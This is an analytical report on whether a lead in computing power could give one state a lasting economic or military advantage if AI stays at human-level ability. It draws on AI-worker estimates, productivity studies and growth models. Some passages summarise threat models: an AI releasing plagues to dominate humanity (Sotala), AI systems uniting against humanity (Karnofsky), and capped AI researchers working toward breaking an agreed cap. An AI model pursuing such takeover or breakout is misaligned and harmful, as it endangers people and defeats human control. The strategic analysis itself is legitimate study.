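# Could a lead in computing power give a decisive advantage if AI never exceeds human ability?

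## What a decisive advantage, a compute lead and a human-level cap are

Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) and world power mostly concern machines that come to think better than people. This report covers the narrower case in which they never do. AI systems that only match skilled people could still do a great deal of work, and a state or company with more computing power than its rivals could run more of them. The question is whether running more of them could give it a lasting economic or military advantage.

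Suppose two rival states have equally capable AI systems, so there is no quality gap between them. Each system can do the cognitive work of a skilled engineer, analyst or programmer, and none can do better. The first state has enough compute (chips, data centres and electricity) to run 50 million systems at once, and the second has enough to run 10 million. A compute lead is the ratio of one side's usable compute to the other's, so the first state's lead is five to one. This report uses "AI worker" to mean one running system that does the work of one skilled person. The term is a unit for counting and does not describe today's systems. The question is what the first state could do with its 40 million extra AI workers that the second could not prevent.

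### What counts as decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the most extreme definition. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are sufficient for complete world domination. An actor could hold such an advantage and never use it. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not suffice now. It adds that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every existing or future attack.

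The term "decisive advantage" is often used for weaker conditions that fall short of world domination. Being ahead means leading on some measure, perhaps briefly. Economic dominance means producing far more than anyone else. Sytsma, in a 2026 report for the research institute RAND, uses "decisive economic advantage" for the case in which feedback widens an economic lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Military superiority means that one side would probably win a war, though it would suffer losses.

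A 2025 post that Mateusz wrote for the research group Convergence Analysis is mainly about the difference between superiority and domination. The United States was stronger by every measure than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but in his judgement it failed in all three to install or keep the governments it wanted. His more extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants use Stone Age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. The island is weaker evidence than the wars, as Mateusz concedes, because no industrial state has much to gain there. But the wars are enough to show that a side with far more resources can still be unable to impose a political outcome without sacrifices it won't accept.

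Britain around 1850 had a large economic lead, dominant industry and the strongest navy, but nothing close to a decisive strategic advantage. Its share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, according to Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). Yet when Britain went to war with Russia in 1854, it fought beside France and the Ottoman Empire, and the peace of 1856 left Russia a great power. Within a few decades, the United States and Germany had built the same kinds of factory and overtaken Britain.

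The United States between 1945 and 1949 is a harder case, because it alone had the atomic bomb. Readers argued over it in the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Joshua Fox thought that the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and building more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another reader, Lumifer, answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a great deal of territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941–42, that its air defences in 1945 were good, and that Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Nobody can settle this counterfactual, but Lumifer's objection seems strong for the first year or two, when the bombs were few, and weaker for the years after. The monopoly clearly gave the United States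 military superiority, but the United States did not use it to disarm its rival, and the monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

Two states with equally able AI but unequal compute look more like Britain and its neighbours than like the United States and its rivals. Britain's lead rested on having more of a kind of machinery that others could learn to build. The American lead rested on a weapon that nobody else had, which is closer to a gap in quality than in quantity.

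### What a cap on ability leaves free

A human-level cap is a technical or agreed limit that keeps each AI system's ability at or below that of skilled humans but does not limit how many systems run. Bostrom distinguished three ways an AI could exceed human ability, which Katja Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 5*, another instalment of the reading group. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all.

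A human-level cap rules out only the last of these, unless it is defined to include further limits. The first state in the example could run its workers faster instead of running more of them, as far as its hardware allows. It could also run each worker on less compute. If its programmers halve the compute each worker needs, without making any worker cleverer, the same chips support 100 million workers. If the second state does not learn the method, the first state's five-to-one lead in chips becomes a ten-to-one lead in workers.

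However, more workers are not interchangeable with faster ones. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet, where a person who worked ten times faster would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner. Extra workers help most when a task splits into parts that can be done at the same time, and they must spend effort communicating with each other, which a single fast worker does not.

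A collective superintelligence would by definition outperform any human organisation, even if each of its members were capped at human ability. The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, which repeats Bostrom's wording, requires only that the group as a whole vastly outstrip every current cognitive system across many general domains; the members may be quite ordinary. Grace's summary lists several advantages AI workers would have as colleagues: an operator can copy them at will with their skills intact, copies can share the same goals, and in some designs they can share memories. A staff of 50 million AI workers with the same goals would be larger and more unified than any human employer's.

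There is serious doubt about how much extra researchers speed up progress. In the comments on the same post, Phil Goetz reported that he had counted significant advances in science and technology from four lists, and that advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists had grown. On his reading, extra researchers now add almost nothing, because the scientific community cannot absorb what they produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and one asked whether anybody believed that science at its eighteenth-century size could keep up today's pace. A count described in a forum comment is weak evidence, but the disagreement about its cause matters for AI workers. Copies that share goals and memories might get around poor organisation, but if the easy discoveries are gone,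 they would find new ones harder to make, as everyone else does.

### Why it matters who is bound by the cap

To keep AI near human level, some developers would train systems to imitate human reasoning, in the expectation that the systems' ability will stay close to that of the people who supplied the examples. In 2023 the company Conjecture proposed "cognitive emulation", meaning systems that reason in humanlike steps people can follow. Another approach is to agree on limits, for which there is a partial precedent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 statement from a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists. One of the statement's proposed red lines is that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. This is much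 weaker than a human-level cap because it limits one dangerous skill and would permit superhuman ability elsewhere.

The effect of a compute lead depends heavily on why the cap holds. Suppose first that the cap is technical, so nobody knows how to build anything better and the limit applies equally to everyone. The side with more compute can then gain an advantage only by running more AI systems, running them faster or more cheaply, or organising them better, and neither side need fear that the other will suddenly produce something cleverer. This case is the easiest to reason about but probably the least realistic. By 2025, Amadori and colleagues could already cite evidence of AI systems surpassing human experts in many fields, including an OpenAI system that finished second in a world programming final.

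Under a verified agreement, by contrast, the parties could build more capable systems but have promised not to, and each lets the other check. According to Grace's summary of Bostrom, each form of superintelligence could, given time, produce the others, which makes such an agreement fragile. Fifty million capped researchers could work on how to build an uncapped one. The larger workforce is therefore valuable partly as preparation for a breakout, in which one party abandons the shared cap.

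A human-level cap means little if only one side observes it. If the state with 50 million AI workers holds them at human level while its rival does not, its greater numbers may or may not make up for the gap in quality. For tasks that people cannot do in practice, adding more human-level workers may not help, and the compute lead could be worth little.

### The argument in five premises

The case that a compute lead could be decisive under a cap runs through five claims.

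1. **Compute buys workers.** An actor with more usable compute can run more AI workers, or faster ones. The cap does not weaken this claim. The exact ratio depends on how much compute each worker needs and on how much each side spends on other things.
2. **Workers raise output.** Additional AI workers produce more goods, more research or more weapons. They do cognitive work, however, and much of what an economy or an army needs also takes land, machines, materials and human hands.
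3. **The output lead persists or grows.** The leader reinvests what it gains and stays ahead. Diffusion works against this, diffusion being the spread of technology to those who did not invent it, whether by trade, copying, espionage or independent rediscovery.
4. **The lead becomes power that rivals cannot answer.** Greater output has to turn into the ability to coerce, and it has to overcome whatever the weaker side can still do in its own defence, including nuclear retaliation.
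5. **Actors who foresee this will race.** Each side builds compute faster than it otherwise would, because it expects the winner to dominate.

Each of the first four claims depends on the ones before it, so all four together are less likely to be true than any one alone. If, for illustration, each had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, all four would be true about 24 per cent of the time. The compute lead could still be valuable if one of the later claims failed, since a state might gain economic dominance or a temporary first-mover advantage but go no further.

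The fifth claim is about beliefs, and governments can act on mistaken beliefs. Mateusz similarly separates four claims in the American case for racing: that an AI that confers a decisive advantage is possible in principle, that the United States could build it soon enough to justify the investment, that American domination would be good, and that racing is still the best policy once rivals respond. Advocates usually defend the last claim and assume the other three. He argues that if they are wrong about feasibility, the race could still leave both sides in a dangerous stand-off without giving either the advantage it wanted.

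### Routes that need no sudden leap

A decisive advantage is often thought to involve an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI in a rapid, self-reinforcing process. A human-level cap rules out such an explosion beyond the human level, but some writers argued well before the current debate that a decisive advantage does not require one.

In the earliest detailed version covered here, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), Kaj Sotala asked which skills an AI would need in order to dominate, and at what level, instead of how fast its general intelligence would rise. He answered that one offensive skill might be enough if it beat the corresponding defence. In his example, an AI becomes good enough at biological warfare to overwhelm human countermeasures, and moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues, then rebuilds with drone factories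 that it has bought legally. Because defenders have to stop every attack and an attacker needs only one success, a small edge in a crucial field could decide the outcome. It might then not matter how much room there is above human intelligence. Sotala added that the attacker must be able to rebuild afterwards and must aim the attack so that it doesn't destroy resources the attacker depends on.

The claim that domination need not require vastly superior intelligence still holds if AI is capped at human level. But Sotala was writing about an AI attacking humanity, and two states with equally able AI are in a different position. The smaller state has 10 million workers of its own to put on defence. If attack is easier than defence, that helps the smaller state too, because it may be unable to dominate anyone and still be able to do unbearable damage. This position fits what *Some conceptual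 highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) calls a "major strategic advantage", meaning advantages sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Two rivals could both have a major strategic advantage, in which case neither would have a decisive advantage over the other, and each would be deterred by the damage the other could do.

Slower routes depend less on any single weapon. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, described one in which AI systems gradually gain power as they make up more of the economy. Davidson, in a 2025 essay for Forethought, applied the idea to countries and asked whether the leader in AI could outgrow everyone else. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that a head start of fixed length matters more as progress speeds up.

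The main reason to doubt these routes is that the leader's technology may spread to other countries. Davidson gives this great weight. He thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, and he is unsure that it would. Mateusz expects any American lead over China to leave a fairly short time to secure it, since China does not have to depend on foreign chips forever. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented under Grace's post in 2014 that he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless its capabilities changed rapidly. He also thought AI was better suited to production than to war, because war needs large investments in personnel and equipment.

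In the survey by Amadori and colleagues, people who expect the first developer of advanced AI to dominate base this on superintelligence and on automated AI research that makes a small lead insurmountable. A second view, which the survey calls the replacement doctrine, is that AI will take over much or even nearly all human work but will not produce military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others. This view is much closer to a human-level cap, and the people who hold it do not expect anyone to win.

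## How many AI workers a compute lead buys, and what they add to output

The claim that compute buys workers comes down to one division. The number of AI workers an actor can run is the number of useful operations its chips perform each second, divided by the number that one worker needs:

workers = (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation) ÷ operations per second per worker

Utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice, is well below 100 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a state has one million chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, which analysts often use as a unit. At 30 per cent utilisation, the state has 3 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second. If one AI worker needs 2 × 10¹³ operations per second, the state can run 15 million workers, and a rival with a fifth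 of the chips can run 3 million.

A human-level cap leaves this arithmetic unchanged.

### How much compute one worker needs

The last input is by far the hardest to estimate. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, based its estimate on tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running its models, at 5 to 30 per cent utilisation, and that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. From these figures and usage statistics, it arrived at about 19 trillion tokens a day.

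It is less clear how many tokens make up a day's work, and Epoch AI estimated this in two ways. The first used the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens over eight hours. The second used programming tasks from a study by the research group METR, on which GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and one million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million over a working day. Combining the two gave a median estimate of 7 million AI workers, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million people.

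Other estimates start from the computing power of the human brain. Epoch AI notes that dividing the same compute by 10¹⁵ operations per second, a rough figure for the brain, gives only about 100,000 workers. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, assumes 10¹⁴. The table applies these figures to the one million chips in the example, at 30 per cent utilisation. The rows based on tokens assume 300 billion operations per token and spread each day's work over 24 hours, because chips run around the clock.

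| Basis for the estimate | Operations per second per worker | Workers on one million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Rough computing power of a brain | 10¹⁵ | 300,000 |
| Karnofsky's assumption | 10¹⁴ | 3 million |
| GPT-5 on programming tasks, most tokens | 2.8 × 10¹³ | 11 million |
| The worked example | 2 × 10¹³ | 15 million |
| GPT-5 on programming tasks, fewest tokens | 2.8 × 10¹² | 108 million |
| Speed of human thought | 8.3 × 10¹¹ | 360 million |

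The answers differ by a factor of 1,200. Using newer data on chips changes the answer much less. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and it split its compute that year about evenly between research and running models for customers. With the example's other inputs, half of those chips could run 13 million workers, or 2.2 million at 5 per cent utilisation.

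Another approach is to count the tokens that AI chips can produce. The world's 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips make up roughly 40 per cent of its AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with about a trillion parameters, they could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000. For comparison, Epoch AI put AI use at Meta at about 1 million output tokens per employee per day, and the allowance of some Apple engineers at about 5 million.

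If one AI worker needs 1 to 5 million tokens a day, the same chips could run 9 to 43 million workers on the long requests, or 350 million to 1.7 billion on the short ones. The token figure is a guess, because the tokens used at Meta and Apple assist people rather than replace them. The lower range of workers is probably more accurate, because an engineer or analyst has to keep a lot of material in mind.

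Long requests use a lot of chip capacity, largely because the chip has to read the stored request back from memory for every new token. Epoch AI notes that memory speed, rather than calculation speed, often limits how fast models run. Capacity for agentic work, in which an AI system does a long task by itself, grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A lead in operations per second may therefore overstate or understate the lead in workers, depending on whose chips have the better memory.

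Most of the uncertainty about the number of AI workers cancels out when two states are compared. If both run equally able AI on equally efficient software, each worker needs the same amount of compute in either state. A state with five times the chips can therefore run five times the workers, whether the totals are 1.5 million and 300,000 or 150 million and 30 million. Leads of that size already exist between countries. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Among the five leading American developers, the one with the most compute had less than three times as much as the one with the least at the end of 2025.

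A lead in chips gives an equal lead in workers only if both sides use the same share of their chips to run them. If the leader spends half its compute on research and the rival only a fifth, a 5:1 lead in chips becomes about 3:1 in workers. A state may also be unable to use all the chips on its territory, since they belong to many owners. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's stock is outside the top developers' control.

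A cap at human ability would probably shift compute towards running AI workers. The researcher Carl Shulman noted in the interview *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* that an AI developer can use compute to train larger AIs or to run more copies of existing ones. Under a cap, training larger AIs is useful only until they reach human level, after which the chips that would have trained the next model could run more copies of the current one.

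### Faster workers and cheaper workers

An operator can use its compute lead to run AI workers faster instead of running more of them, but the gain in speed is not always proportional to the number of workers given up. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the trade-off between the cost of each token and the speed at which a model produces tokens one after another. Epoch AI's 2026 calculation shows the source of this trade-off. To produce the next token, a rack of 72 chips has to read the whole model, about 500 gigabytes, from memory. One reading can serve every conversation the rack is handling at that moment, so each token costs less when the rack serves many users at once.

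In the idealised version of Epoch AI's model, with 8,000-token requests, a rack that serves 100 users gives each about 1,090 tokens per second, or 109,000 in total. If it serves 869 users, each gets about 770 and the total rises to about 670,000. Giving each user 40 per cent more speed therefore reduces the rack's total output by more than four-fifths. Above 869 users, the speed of calculation becomes the limit, so doubling the number of users halves the speed each one gets and leaves the total unchanged. Real racks are slower, and Epoch AI cut its estimates considerably after comparing them with hardware tests.

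A state with enough compute for 15 million AI workers could instead run at most 1.5 million at ten times the speed, and beyond some speed it would get far fewer. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects a computing cluster to be able to run millions of instances of a model at 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that the physical world or other software may not respond quickly enough for them to use that speed. With a 5:1 compute lead, a state could match its rival's 3 million workers and run each of its own up to five times as fast, which would help most with tasks that can't be split up and done in parallel.

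More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI workers. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of that fall presumably comes from cheaper chips. But even a 9-fold gain in software efficiency, if only the rival made it, would outweigh a 5:1 lead in hardware, giving the rival 27 million workers against the leader's 15 million.

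Such savings matter more under a cap, because researchers can still make AI workers cheaper even if they can't make them smarter. But a lead in software efficiency may be harder to keep than a lead in chips. As Shulman observed in the same interview, people can copy software freely, whereas every additional piece of hardware costs money.

### Counting the people who already work

Each state also has human workers, and including them shrinks the ratio. Suppose the compute leader has 170 million human workers and its rival has 770 million, roughly the size of the American and Chinese labour forces. (The figures in this and the following calculations are illustrations, not forecasts.) If the leader adds 15 million AI workers and the rival adds 3 million, their totals are 185 million and 773 million, so the 5:1 lead in AI workers barely changes the balance.

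At a constant 5:1 ratio of AI workers, the leader's total workforce, human and AI, matches the rival's only when the leader has 750 million AI workers and the rival has 150 million. Each side then has 920 million workers. To have twice the rival's total, the leader would need about 2.3 billion AI workers against 460 million. Whether the leader can reach these numbers depends heavily on how many AI workers each chip can run, which did not affect the ratio between the two states. On the worked example's assumptions, 750 million AI workers would need 50 million chips, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at the equivalent of a little more than 15 million H100s. If AI workers need only as many tokens as human thought, about 2 million chips would be enough.

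Total headcount is a crude measure because it counts a farm labourer and an AI engineer equally, although AI workers do only cognitive work. If a quarter of each human workforce did cognitive work, the leader would match its rival in that work once it had about 190 million AI workers to the rival's 38 million. In small professions, the number of human workers hardly matters. Epoch AI put the total staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000. If the leader assigned just a tenth of its 15 million AI workers to the same research, and the rival a tenth of its 3 million, they would add 1.5 million and 300,000 researchers respectively, and the ratio between them would remain close to 5:1. A compute lead therefore has the most effect where a state can concentrate it, and much less when it is spread across the whole economy.

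Karnofsky's essay estimates that the developer of the first AI able to do a remote worker's job could use the compute that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He assumed that the AI would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run, so the training compute could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Several hundred million copies would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Google, more than 100 times the American armed forces with their reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and do research on how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

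Karnofsky set superintelligence aside, so his argument about numbers still applies if AI never exceeds human ability. But it relies on training an AI taking vastly more computation than running it. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 2,000 times fewer than he assumed. If an AI worker needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, that much computation would provide about 160,000 years of work, roughly what the staff of one very large company does in a year. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, though, and at that pace they would reach the size he assumed in less than five years.

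The essay is also about AI systems that join forces against humanity, not about one state against another. Karnofsky considered the objection that no company or government could dominate if many of them had AI. He replied that this would not help if AI systems everywhere were on the same side. His reply does not apply to two states whose AI workers follow orders, because each state's AI workers would be on its own side. His argument still applies in that AI workers could become so numerous that human workforces would matter little, and the ratio of the two states' total workforces would then approach the ratio of their compute.

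### Machines, energy and other scarce inputs

Even a 5:1 lead in labour would give less than a 5:1 lead in output if the two states had the same machines and buildings. Economists often write output as K⁰·³ × L⁰·⁷, where K is capital and L is labour. In this formula, five times the labour with the same capital gives 5⁰·⁷, or about 3.1, times the output. Each worker has a fifth as much capital and produces about 62 per cent as much.

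This may still be too favourable to the leader. In that formula, labour can make up for a shortage of capital without limit, so that enough planners could eventually replace any number of missing lorries. Many inputs instead complement each other: each is of little use without the other, and the scarce one sets the limit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, use a more general formula that covers both cases. If one input rises by a factor A and the others stay fixed, output rises by a factor of

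(θ × A^r + 1 − θ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ is the input's initial weight in production, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. As σ approaches 1, the result approaches that of the simpler formula, in which a weight of 0.7 and five times the labour give 3.1 times the output. If σ is 0.25, the same fivefold increase gives only 1.48 times the output, and an unlimited increase would give 1.49 times. When inputs are such strong complements, the first few multiples of labour provide nearly all the output that more labour can ever add. A larger compute lead would then add almost no output until the state also had more of whatever was scarce.

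Demirer and colleagues estimated the value of 0.25 for software production, so it is weak evidence about steelmaking or farming. But the general point probably applies to much of an economy. AI workers could design a factory in a day, but the state would still have to find the steel, electricity and people to build it.

### What happened when programmers used AI

Software is the best place to test how much complements matter, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, using data on which AI tools each had adopted. They matched each adopter with a similarly active user from the same week one year earlier, then compared how the two users' activity changed.

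The researchers followed the code through several stages. Programmers save their work in small batches called commits, combine these into larger changes that colleagues review, and eventually publish a release that others can use. With all three generations of AI tools, from autocompletion to agents that work unattended, commits rose by 180 per cent, the number of projects developers worked on by 50 per cent, and releases by 30 per cent. The gains shrank most sharply early in the process. Agents that work alongside a developer raised the amount of code written by 741 per cent, but releases by only 20 per cent.

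Demirer and colleagues then looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps had increased overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. Either the extra apps were poor or users were slow to find them, and the data do not show which. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, and developers who adopt AI may differ from those who do not in ways that matching cannot correct for. Still, the difference between 180 and 30 per cent is large, and it is consistent with people at the later stages being unable to keep up.

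*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer set engineers the goal, in June 2025, of doubling their output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for approval. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they began using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

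Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the company, the researchers' main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use the tools, and two stricter methods gave smaller and statistically weaker results. The firm was also unusually well placed to benefit, with no limit on AI use, so He and colleagues suggest treating the effects as an upper bound for the industry.

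Two other results from the firm are more useful for judging a compute lead. Spending on its main AI tool rose about twentyfold per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 a month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Some of the new spending replaced an earlier tool, but output clearly grew far less than spending on AI. The gains also depended on the surrounding code. Output rose by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022 and by 12 per cent in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

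The bottleneck at this company was human review. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a reviewer left a written comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The rate at which developers had to undo changes did not rise, although He and colleagues caution that this is a coarse measure that would miss many defects.

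These results can support either side. They show that large gains in one task can shrink before they reach the final product. But the AI tools in both studies could not do everything a skilled programmer does, whereas an AI worker, by definition, could do all of it, including code review. The company was already moving towards AI review, and the coarse measures of quality did not get worse. If AI workers of human ability existed, human review would limit output only where a law, a contract or caution required a person to approve the work, and a state afraid of its rival might drop such requirements. The lasting limits would be physical, such as machines, energy and the time experiments take.

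### Research, where a compute lead could matter most

Extra researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. Economists represent this with a parallelisation penalty, an exponent below 1 on the number of researchers. If the exponent is 0.5, five times as many researchers make progress about 2.2 times as fast (5⁰·⁵). To go five times as fast, the leader would need 25 times as many researchers. The value 0.5 is again an illustration, and the penalty might be smaller for AI workers that share memories and goals.

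Experiments can limit research even more tightly. In AI research, they run on the same chips as the AI workers, so every extra researcher leaves less compute for testing ideas. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* concludes that if an AI researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher, a company should run no copies of it. A human-level cap would guarantee that condition. On this view, a 5:1 compute lead would still speed up AI research, but the extra compute would go to experiments rather than more researchers.

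The conclusion is too strong as a general rule because it assumes that the best human researchers already produce more good ideas than the available chips can test. A laboratory with only a few such researchers could gain a lot from AI workers of the same standard. And in fields such as mathematics, where testing an idea may take little compute, experiments compete less with AI workers for chips.

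*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), by Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, argues that strategic advantage may soon depend less on scarce experts and more on plentiful, energy-efficient compute. The argument applies to technical problems that need several kinds of expertise but whose solutions are inexpensive to check, such as breaking codes and detecting undersea vehicles. Half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, might take a year and perhaps a million dollars to produce one promising idea for a code-breaking method. AI agents could generate and test a thousand methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars.

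This argument doesn't require AI that is cleverer than people, so a human-level cap would leave it almost intact. At $300 for a thousand attempts, each attempt costs 30 cents, so AI is cheaper if its chance of success per attempt is more than about one three-millionth of the human team's. This is only a cost comparison, though, with no example of a discovery made this way. Generous and colleagues say that no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents could find on such problems, and they want the United States to try it at scale. Many weapons also need physical tests, so they are not among the problems that are cheap to check.

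For problems inside that class, the parallelisation penalty may be small, because the attempts can run at the same time. Suppose each attempt has the same small chance of success, independent of the rest. The side that makes five times as many attempts will be the first to find a solution five times out of six. If the rival's whole effort has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, the leader's has about 41 per cent. If the rival's has a 90 per cent chance, both sides will probably succeed, and the leader mainly gains time. A compute lead is therefore most valuable on problems that the rival would probably fail to solve. But copies of one AI system are unlikely to make independent attempts. If they keep proposing the same ideas, most of the leader's extra attempts will repeat earlier failures.

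## When the larger economy pulls away from the rest

A lead in compute may let a state produce more than its rival, but whether its lead in output lasts depends on what happens when both reinvest. Each year, both states spend part of their output on chips, machines and power stations, which raise their output the next year. In growth theory, the branch of economics that studies this process, the ratio of the larger economy to the smaller can shrink, stay the same or grow as both expand.

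### Three regimes of growth

Suppose AI does all the cognitive work in both states but people still do the physical work. Each state can build more chips, machines and AI workers, but it cannot quickly add human workers. As an illustration, let output be X⁰·⁶ × H⁰·⁴, where X is everything the state can build, including AI workers, and H is the number of people doing physical work. A state with five times its rival's X and the same H produces about 2.6 times as much. But each unit of its X produces only about half as much as a unit of the rival's, because five times as many machines and AI workers depend on the same number of people.

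Each further unit of investment adds less than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. If both states reinvest the same share of their output, the rival's stock of machines and AI workers grows faster in percentage terms, and the leader's advantage shrinks. In the long run, the ratio of their outputs settles at the ratio of their physical workforces. In the earlier example, the leader has 170 million workers and the rival has 770 million. If the same share of each does physical work, and the rival's people are as skilled and its technology is as good, the rival ends up well ahead.

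The result changes if machines can do the physical work too. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews what happens when machines can replace people throughout production. In the simplest case, output is A × K, where K is the stock of machines, including AI workers and robots, and A is how many machines one machine can build in a year. Doubling the stock doubles output (constant returns). The economy grows at a yearly rate of s × A − d, where s is the share of output it invests and d is the share of machines that wear out each year. A large economy and a small one therefore grow at the same rate if s, A and d are the same for both.

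That rate could be very high. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) uses an example from earlier work by Korinek and Suh in which A is 0.5, the economy invests 56 per cent of its output, and 10 per cent of machines wear out each year. The economy grows by 18 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent in rich countries today, and doubles roughly every four years. If two economies of sizes 60 and 40 both grew at this rate, they would reach 120 and 80 in that time. The gap between them would double, but the larger would still be 1.5 times the size of the smaller.

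Under constant returns, a follower can overtake the leader by investing a larger share of its output. If the economy of 40 invested 56 per cent of its output and the economy of 60 invested 46 per cent, they would grow at 18 and 13 per cent a year, and the smaller economy would be ahead within ten years.

A head start can also change the ratio. In Latham-Proença's main scenario, growth in the leading economies rises from 2 to 18 per cent over 15 years, and poorer countries follow the same path ten years later. The delay leaves a poorer country with about a fifth of the income it would otherwise have had, and it stays at that fraction. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI*, the post that the model accompanies, gives the historical parallel of Mali, where output per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth now. But by the same formula,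 a one-year delay would leave a country only about 15 per cent poorer, and a short delay is probably the better comparison for two rivals that already have equally able AI.

Under increasing returns, a larger economy grows faster because it is larger. Its growth is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate rises as the economy expands. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) traces increasing returns to the fact that any number of people or machines can use the same idea at once. A better robot design takes the same research whether a state builds a thousand robots or a billion. A state that doubles its machines and also improves its designs therefore more than doubles its output.

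However, accelerating growth alone does not widen the ratio between two economies. In one of Aghion and colleagues' examples, machines do all the production and technology improves at a steady rate for reasons outside the model. The growth rate rises every year, but if two states use the same technology, it rises equally in both and the ratio stays fixed. The larger economy pulls away only if its size gives it better technology than the smaller one can use.

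Aghion and colleagues suggest that incomes might diverge if only rich countries can afford machines that copy new technology almost instantly, because poorer countries would have to put more of their own researchers to work on imitation. They were describing superintelligent machines, but a shortage of compute could have a similar effect even if machines are only as capable as people.

### What capped AI workers could do for growth

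Even if AI never exceeds human ability, a state can accumulate AI workers as it accumulates machines. Doing so gives constant returns only if robots can do physical work about as well as people, which is also possible under that limit. If people keep some essential tasks, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When it is below 1, Aghion and colleagues find that the tasks left to people hold back the whole economy. When it is exactly 1, growth can explode even if people still do half the tasks in production and half in research, provided new ideas raise output by enough.

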